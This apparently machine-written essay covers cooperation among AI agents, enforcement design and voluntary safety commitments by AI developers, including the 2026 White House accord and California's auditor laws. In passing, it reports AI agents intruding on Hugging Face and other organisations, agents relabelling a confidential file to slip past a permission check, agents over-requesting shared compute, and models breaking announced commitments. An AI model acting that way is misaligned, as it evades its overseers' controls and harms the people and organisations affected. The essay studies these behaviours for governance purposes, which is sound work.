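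Huang and colleagues also prove a general result about such gaps. Suppose five agents share a lake of 100 fish, which can sustain a catch of 12 each in good months but only 6 in bad ones. The agents can tell which kind of month it is, but they can't prove it to whoever enforces the limit. A fixed limit of 6 needlessly restricts the catch in good months, and a limit of 12 lets the agents deplete the lake in bad ones. Agents that cared about the group's long-run catch would adjust how much they took without being forced to.

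The proof assumes that, in some situations, no available mechanism makes the best outcome an equilibrium. This assumption almost immediately implies a loss for selfish agents, so the important question is when it holds. Huang and colleagues show that it holds when a breach leaves the same evidence as compliance, or when the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from a breach. The same two limits applied to fines in the contribution game. The result doesn't cover settings where a contract can specify everything relevant and payments can be as large as needed.

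### How much the prosocial results show

The prosocial agents had an easier task than the word "prosocial" suggests. In a fishing version of the experiment, they had no private gain to give up, because the prompt said that an agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would receive a reward of 50. The experiment shows that agents with a shared goal cooperate well, but not that training can give agents such a goal or that the goal would survive a real conflict with their operators' interests.

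Without that prompt, most of the models showed little concern for others. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to its partner's payoff in simple two-player games. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, gave it at least 80% as much weight as its own payoff. The estimate was about 10% for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three. *CoopEval*, another comparison of models in social dilemmas, also found that recent models consistently defected in single-round games, with or without extended reasoning.

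Talk looks more effective in the middle column of the table, where agents with no prompt about their goals did about as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one. But the agents without an agreement couldn't communicate, and at least one prompt in the agreement condition told agents to honour their commitment. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from obeying that instruction, which an operator could leave out.

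In the fishing version, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 fish, out of a possible 600 over 12 months. Unenforced agreements added about 30. Enforced contracts didn't increase the catch, partly because the agents wrote far too cautious limits and revised them in only 12% of the rounds when a better contract was available. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* warns of a related problem, that incentives lose their effect as participants adapt to them, unless someone updates the institution.

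### Good agents, bad results

Agents that all try to help can still interfere with one another. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each agent could see what all four tasks needed and submitted one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, the system scaled them all down in proportion.

Agents built on GPT-4.1 Mini achieved 99.7% of the best possible result when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, but only 82.5% when it told them to maximise everyone's. Some reasoned that serving the whole group justified asking for more than their own task required. Suppose 100 units are shared in proportion to requests among four agents whose tasks need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. If the first agent asks for 100 on the group's behalf and the others ask for what they need, the requests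 total 190. The first agent then gets about 53 units and the other three share about 47, although they need 90.

Abdullah X noticed this result only after the main analysis, and it concerns one small model, so it needs a separate test. But when the prompt stated a limit of 30 units and told agents to request only what they needed, the excessive requests stopped and the result rose to 93%, without any penalties.

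Concern for other agents can also harm people outside the group. In the market that two firms divided between them, a firm that broke the arrangement gained $200 and cost its rival $600. An agent that valued the rival's profit more than a third as much as its own firm's would keep to the arrangement, and buyers would keep paying the higher price. Training agents to care about others therefore helps only if they care about everyone their actions affect.

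Several papers from 2026 conclude that safety researchers should test agents together, under the rules they will face. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this evaluating the "model-in-institution". Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also argues that aligning each model will not be enough. He opens with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Many of those agents knowingly took part in an intrusion, so the attack is weak evidence about agents that are each acceptable on their own, and the computing example illustrates the point better.

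Törnberg adds that agents built on the same model may share the same mistakes. If ten copies of an agent approve a decision, their agreement may be worth little more than one approval. Better training would make such mistakes rarer without making the copies independent. He proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and having them record their judgements before seeing one another's.

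The ICML paper calls for sanctions that agents can understand and that are legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than for more punishment. It lists cascades of punishment among the ways a group of agents can fail. These conditions matter because a single false report can remove a good agent for the rest of a run, as happened in Ye and Steinhardt's simplest scheme. Törnberg similarly wants institutions to record the reasons for their decisions and allow independent appeals.

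### When a written rule was enough

In another of Abdullah X's experiments, clear instructions worked as well as enforcement. An agent at one company held a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. It could choose a specialist in its own company or a more rewarding one at another company, but sending the file outside required approval.

| What governed the agent | Runs with a breach (of 384) |
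| --- | --- |
| No stated rule | 46 |
| A brief rule | 27 |
| A detailed rule | 0 |
| Software that checked the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checked the file's original permission | 0 |

With the detailed rule, no agent tried to send the file out without permission. The software that checked the original permission blocked attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task lawfully. The software that checked only the current label allowed 22 breaches, because some agents relabelled the file and then sent it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them, though nobody had told it to look for a loophole.

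This supports the case for well-trained agents, but the agents in this test had little to gain by disobeying. The forbidden route earned 10 points, while asking for approval before using the same outside specialist earned 9. In the collusion experiment, where breaking the rule could be worth hundreds of dollars a round, a written prohibition had no reliable effect. The detailed rule also stated that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, while agents given the brief rule had to work that out themselves.

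### What greater capability can replace

More capable agents may need less help from institutions even if they are no kinder. Han (2026) compared better models with better rules for sharing information in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* In one task, 16 clue cards together identified which of 12 answers was right. Four 8-billion-parameter models each read four different cards, software checked their notes against the cards, and a final model received the combined table. This arrangement scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model without this help, using the same number of model calls.

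No agent in this task gained by hiding a clue, so the result is about organising evidence rather than enforcing a norm. The larger model could reason better about the clues it had, but it couldn't deduce clues that had never been brought together.

Han's simulation of repeated reporting is closer to enforcement. Some agents could report an option that benefited them instead of the one their private evidence suggested. Auditing 10% of reports, with later consequences for the agents caught, raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Giving the agents better evidence without audits raised it only to 40%.

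The audits worked only if an inspector could recognise a fabricated report. When Han made that impossible, none of the four levels of sanction improved accuracy. The simulation's rules guarantee this outcome, so it illustrates the earlier point about fines but isn't new evidence about how AI agents behave.

The agents that misreported in these tests were simulated. When Han gave real Llama and Mistral models the same opportunity, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, with or without audits. They may have been honest by default, or the temptation may have been too weak or too hard to notice. In the announcement games, where agents often gained by breaking their word, they did so more than half the time.

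Stronger models could sometimes do the institution's work themselves in three further tests, which required models to track changing facts, decide which expert to rely on, and interpret reports from agents with a reason to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the institution's rules in any test, because it could work out the same information from the raw records. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited somewhat, and DeepSeek V3.2 benefited a lot. Han ran each test only ten times per model, and newer models may need even less help.

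A capable agent can sort and interpret records in place of an institution, but it can't replace an inspection that produces evidence nobody else has. An agent that interprets other agents' reports well may still be dishonest in its own. Some early reasoning models were among the worst free riders in the punishment experiments.

### When character can replace penalties

Penalties matter least when one company runs all the agents and can train, instruct and test them itself, and they matter more once outsiders can join. In the contribution game, a selfish agent that withholds ends with 10 units more than each caring agent that contributes. An operator that compares those results has a reason to switch to a selfish agent, and if every operator does so, they all end up worse off than if none had. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse. Enforcement can therefore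 protect caring agents by making sure that they don't end up with less than selfish ones.

Preventing cheating can offer the same protection. In Ng and Shen's market, honest traders with a mediator kept earning more as cheats arrived. They then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents that tried to turn honest traders against one another. The most effective agents cited real trades and invented bad motives for them that no one could disprove. These agents cut honest traders' earnings by 13%, but the market survived because traders could still use the mediator when they didn't trust each other.

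It is also hard to rely on an agent's character when nobody knows who owns the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial training and prompts help only when providers and users choose to use them. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before they interact. But an operator may refuse to reveal its model or prompt, or may change them after the inspection. Someone would have to certify agents and penalise operators that misused the certificates, so this scheme would itself need enforcement.

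Good behaviour in a test also may not show whether an agent can do without enforcement. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that cooperate because it serves their own goals from agents that value others' welfare for its own sake. The two may act alike until cooperation stops serving the agent's own goals. Researchers could try to tell them apart by changing what an agent gains or what it believes about its partner, and checking whether it still cooperates.

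Character matters most where inspection can't show how well the work was done. If nobody can tell a careful safety test from a careless one, the threat of a fine can't ensure careful testing, but an agent or employee who cares about the result may do the test properly. Enforcement can still cover the parts that leave evidence, such as whether the test took place.

Even agents that care about everyone affected can disagree about what a rule requires. One may think the lake can sustain a catch of 10 fish per agent while another thinks 8 is the limit, and neither is cheating. They need a recognised way to settle on a number and to change it when they learn more. If one then catches too much by mistake, a correction will usually be enough.

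## Have AI developers kept the rules they agreed to?

Since 2023, the companies that train AI models have made several joint promises about safety, none of which set a penalty for breaking them. Such promises may be enough if each developer would hold back as long as its rivals did, but not if each gains by racing regardless of what the others do.

### What kind of race developers are in

Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of testing. Their customers are worth 10 units in total. If both wait or both release early, they get 5 each, and if only one releases early, it takes all 10. If one or both release early, there is also an accident, and each developer loses the same *D* units through lost trust and new restrictions. The first developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

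| | Second developer waits | Second developer releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer waits | 5, 5 | −*D*, 10 − *D* |
| First developer releases early | 10 − *D*, −*D* | 5 − *D*, 5 − *D* |

If *D* is 3, a developer whose rival waits gets 7 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the developer gets 2 by also releasing early and −3 by waiting. This is a social dilemma because each developer does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both waited than if both released early.

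If *D* is 6, a developer whose rival waits gets only 4 by releasing early, so it would rather wait too. If the rival releases early, waiting earns −6 and releasing early too earns −1. Each developer now wants to wait if it is confident that the other will, as in Aumann's game of the two hunters. Waiting is the better choice only if the rival is more than 5/6 likely to wait. If a developer needed the same confidence that five rivals would all wait, believing that each was 95% likely to wait wouldn't be enough, since the chance that all five would wait is only 77%.

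A modest penalty can turn the dilemma into the easier game. With *D* at 3, a fine of 3 units makes waiting better for a developer whose rival also waits (5 against 4), but not for one whose rival releases early. Only a fine above 5 would make waiting better in both cases. A small fine could therefore be enough to get both developers to wait if each also had credible assurance that the other would, though neither the fine nor the assurance would be enough alone.

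According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), developers cooperate more readily if they trust one another, share the gains, lose little by being the only one to cooperate, gain little by being the only one to defect, and all suffer when nobody cooperates. Most of these conditions correspond to entries in this table.

Some evidence suggests that when one AI developer has an accident, the others share the damage. After OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations in 2026, the whole industry came under political pressure. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. A developer that expects to suffer for a rival's accident has a reason to want all developers to be careful.

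The gains from racing are also large. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express, describes companies that seek trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, but the first version of the game would lead a company to act this way.

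The developers may also disagree about which game they are in, because nobody knows the size of *D*. If one developer believes *D* is 6 and the other believes it is 3, the second will release early whatever the first promises. If the first understands this, it will release early too.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

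The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

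Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so their scores are better evidence of whether outsiders can check a company's promises than of whether the company kept them. A company with a low score may guard its weights well without disclosing how. But outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that has done nothing, so neither the public nor a rival can respond to the difference.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, each agreed to publish how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

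Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with published policies. By then 20 had signed the agreement, so about two-fifths of the signatories had not kept even this part of it. The promise to abandon a dangerous model is much harder to assess, because each company decides for itself what level of risk is too high and can raise that level to go ahead without breaking its word.

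### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic unilaterally pledged to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

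Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Other developers would continue, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The explanation fits both versions of the game, because a developer that waits while its rival releases early gets −*D*, the worst result in the table, whether *D* is 3 or 6. Anthropic's decision therefore doesn't show whether it would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same. The exception for a significant lead also makes sense in both versions, since a company that is far ahead loses few customers by waiting.

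Anthropic made the change openly, and a company needs some way to correct a policy that no longer makes sense. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a developer can cancel when keeping it becomes a burden. Anthropic had made the pledge to nobody in particular, so no other company had a say in dropping it. A joint agreement that bound all the leading developers would have weakened the stated reason for dropping the pledge.

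### The pacing statements of September 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed three steps: external evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Employees of AI companies addressed the same subject in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

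OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that his company would also admit embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. One would expect a quick matching promise from developers that want to hold back as long as others do. But the promises did not require either company to delay a model, which would be a much greater sacrifice, so the exchange is weak evidence about what they would do if holding back meant losing customers.

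Evaluators could still make it easier for developers to agree to slow down. In the version of the game where *D* is 6, a developer needs to be more than 5/6 sure that its rival will wait. The rival's promise can't make it that sure, because a developer that planned to release early would promise the same thing, but a report from an outsider who can see the rival's training runs could. Anthropic doesn't want to publish information about its computing power or training, but it could let an evaluator examine this information and report only a conclusion, much as a mediator can pass on part of what each side has said.

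Evaluation works only if the evaluator can report bad news. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in generous terms, but it also knows from experience what a developer can withhold.

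### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the four layers of controls that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

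1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
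4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so the accord included the first of Amodei's steps but not the second.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test the controls or what they must report. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and they don't have to publish the results.

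The accord provides some way to state and revise rules, through the companies' regular meetings, and to detect breaches, through the internal teams and auditors. But each company's board judges its own company's conduct. If Google thought that Meta had hired an auditor in name only, the accord gives it no body to complain to, and Meta would face no consequence if Google were right.

Some developers that joined earlier agreements also did not sign the accord. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments. No Chinese developer signed, although Zhipu AI had joined the Seoul pledge. Amodei endorsed Trump's call to preserve the American lead in AI. A signatory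 that worries about losing that lead may treat a Chinese rival's progress as a reason not to wait.

### What the signatories did next

Amodei had promised that independent evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in some of the talks.

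Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text. Anthropic's approval right is hard to reconcile with publication free of editorial control, even if it applies only until a new firm gains experience.

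On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

OpenAI took longer and set narrower terms. On 16 November it described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

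| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well its monitors work |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

These are short projects with limited access. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Each evaluator receives the material that OpenAI considers necessary for its task. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

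OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports the reports' conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can judge. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

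These terms let the public notice when something is missing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. He notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the accord but didn't mention the pledge.

His reading suggests a risk in weak joint agreements. An evaluator with limited access for six weeks could count as an "independent external auditor or evaluator" under the accord, which sets no minimum. Once six companies have signed such a rule, any of them can cite it as the standard, even if that company had earlier promised more on its own. It is too soon to say that OpenAI has done this, because it calls the agreements a first phase.

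Employees are another possible source of information about breaches. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a report in Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

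On 3 December, officials met all six signatories and the companies agreed to some deadlines, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls.
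- Each would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

The deadline for hiring auditors suggests that some signatories still had none two months after signing. The dates made the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't. But the parts that are easiest to check aren't necessarily the most important. A company can meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor for a narrow task, and the auditor could start work before the company has any minimum standards to be audited against. Missing a deadline would cause a company some embarrassment, but the White House announced no other penalty.

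### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry has had voluntary rules for much longer than AI developers have. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded later that decade with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but for years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

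King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They took the toxic emissions that roughly 3,600 American chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's figure with what they would expect for its size and industry. This let them compare members with chemical companies that had not joined.

Companies that joined tended to pollute more than those that didn't, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records had a particular incentive to join, because they could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

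Companies chose whether to join, so something else might have caused the slower improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined.

The same two researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while people who live nearby bear most of the harm from steady pollution. A voluntary code may help a company prevent explosions, which was already in its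 interest, without leading it to cut pollution that mainly harms its neighbours.

If the same pattern holds for AI, developers should be more willing to follow rules against failures that embarrass them, such as an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company, than rules against harms that are gradual, hard to trace or borne by other people. The accord mentions models that enter other systems in unintended ways, a kind of failure that had already damaged the reputations of three signatories.

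The comparison is imperfect. King and Lenox could measure emissions at thousands of plants over ten years, while only a few companies train the most advanced models and nobody has a comparable measure of how careful they are. The accord also included outside auditors from the start, whereas Responsible Care added them only in the 2000s. But the chemical association could threaten to expel a member, while a company that abandons the accord has no membership to lose.

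### The case for voluntary agreements

Voluntary agreements can start quickly. Sixteen days after the accord was signed, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, so it would probably have done so anyway, but few legislatures could have produced the same result within five weeks of Amodei's essay. The July 2023 promises also came when the United States had no general law on the safety of advanced models.

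They also let companies and evaluators learn what a sensible rule would require. Nobody yet knows how much access an evaluator needs, how long an assessment should take or how to protect trade secrets without hiding the findings, so legislators passing a law in September 2026 would have had to guess. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different terms, and METR is working under both. If METR finds problems under one company's terms that it could not have found under the other's, the next agreement can adopt the better terms.

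Some voluntary standards later acquire legal force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments from July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the idea that developers should test models before release survived. His own order of June 2026 set up another voluntary framework, which Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), regards as a continuation of the 2023 approach with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

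The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." According to the National Law Review, this may be the accord's most interesting line, because Congress could require the same controls and audits and let regulators set minimum standards for them. The Review adds that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may remain useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

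An agreement can also delay the law that would enforce it. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to address public concern while avoiding new government rules. If voters and politicians believe the companies have solved the problem, they may stop pressing for anything stronger. The companies may also write the standards to suit what they already do.

Even so, a public promise gives critics a specific standard for judging a company. Mowshowitz could argue that OpenAI had fallen short because Altman had named a level of access. Such criticism is a mild sanction, but it can affect whether customers trust a company and whether researchers want to work there. Companies that keep their promises may also come to favour a law, because a developer that already pays for thorough outside audits loses little if its rivals have to pay for them too.

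## What kinds of institution could hold AI developers to common rules?

The developers' joint promises, including the White House accord, gave no one outside a company the job of deciding whether it had broken a promise or penalising it if it had. Five kinds of institution could do that, and each divides the functions of an enforceable rule differently.

| | States the rule | Detects a breach | Rules on it | Penalises it | Revises the rule |
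| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry body | The companies together | Inspectors from the body | The body | Other companies, insurers or a regulator | The companies together |
| Licensed private verifiers | Government sets goals, verifiers fill in the details | The verifier | The verifier, under government review | Loss of the verifier's approval | Verifiers, or government for the goals |
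| Statute and regulator | Legislators, and partly the developer | Auditors, employees and officials | A regulator or court | A regulator or court | Legislators or the regulator |
| Liability and general law | Courts and legislators | Injured people and consumer agencies | A court | Damages or court orders | Later judgments and laws |
| Agreement between states | Governments | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Governments, or a joint body | Other governments | Governments, by consent |

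### An industry body

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 damaged trust in every American company that ran a reactor. The same year, those companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies. The team watches the staff at work and compares their work with INPO's written objectives. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

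INPO does not publish the ratings, but they reach the people whose opinion matters to a plant's managers. Joseph Rees (1994) describes in *Hostages of Each Other* how chief executives learn one another's results at a yearly meeting. An insurer that the companies own together considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, backs up both pressures with its power to close a plant.

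The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. Its criticism apparently had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

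AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its founding announcement gave it no power to inspect or penalise members, so it can help to state rules but has much less power than INPO to enforce them.

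AI developers would find it difficult to copy INPO. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost few customers by showing another company how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. The inspectors would have to be outsiders, like the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums based on the inspectors' ratings, because AI has no long record of disasters from which to estimate the risk.

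Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if the parties mean well. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). If four developers agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat the delay as the same kind of restraint. An agreement to run the same tests is easier to defend, because each company could still choose its own release date.

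Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals also protect the public. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million between them. AI developers that meet to choose a safety standard could also settle on a low one. A law that makes every developer wait avoids both the antitrust risk and the risk that rivals agree on a low standard, because obeying it requires no agreement between them. American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a law.

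### Licensed private verifiers

Governments may lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments license private firms to write them. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and every developer would have to hire a licensed firm and follow its rules. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve that outcome, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm that failed to achieve it.

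Developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient firm, so the government must be able to recognise leniency. If accidents are common, it can do this by counting them. But suppose the clients of a strict firm have a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and those of a lenient firm 4%. After five years, the strict firm would have a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one 82%, so the government would learn almost nothing from their records. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from the firms.

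California adopted part of this idea in September 2026. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a false audit report. But the law expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier. An earlier version, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a state commission on AI standards and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final text includes neither provision.

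A developer may still want an audit in case of a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, a court can consider whether the system had an audit that met a standard identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The law takes effect in January 2027, so no verifier could have a designation in December 2026. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

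A companion law regulates the auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering with the state. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and a state agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

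Auditors will still depend on the companies they audit. SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can hire a different verifier next time. The National Law Review contrasts this arrangement with an auditor appointed by a government agency.

Suppose an auditor has five equally valuable clients and will lose any client it reports on unfavourably. If it hides a serious problem at one of them, it keeps all five unless the state finds out and removes it from the register, in which case it loses them all. A selfish auditor will therefore report the problem only if the state would catch it hiding one more than 20% of the time. With two clients, the figure rises to 50%. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so auditors that specialise in them may have few clients.

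An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

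A state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, though SB 813 doesn't provide for this. Repeating their work would be harder than measuring the smoke from a chimney twice and comparing the numbers, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

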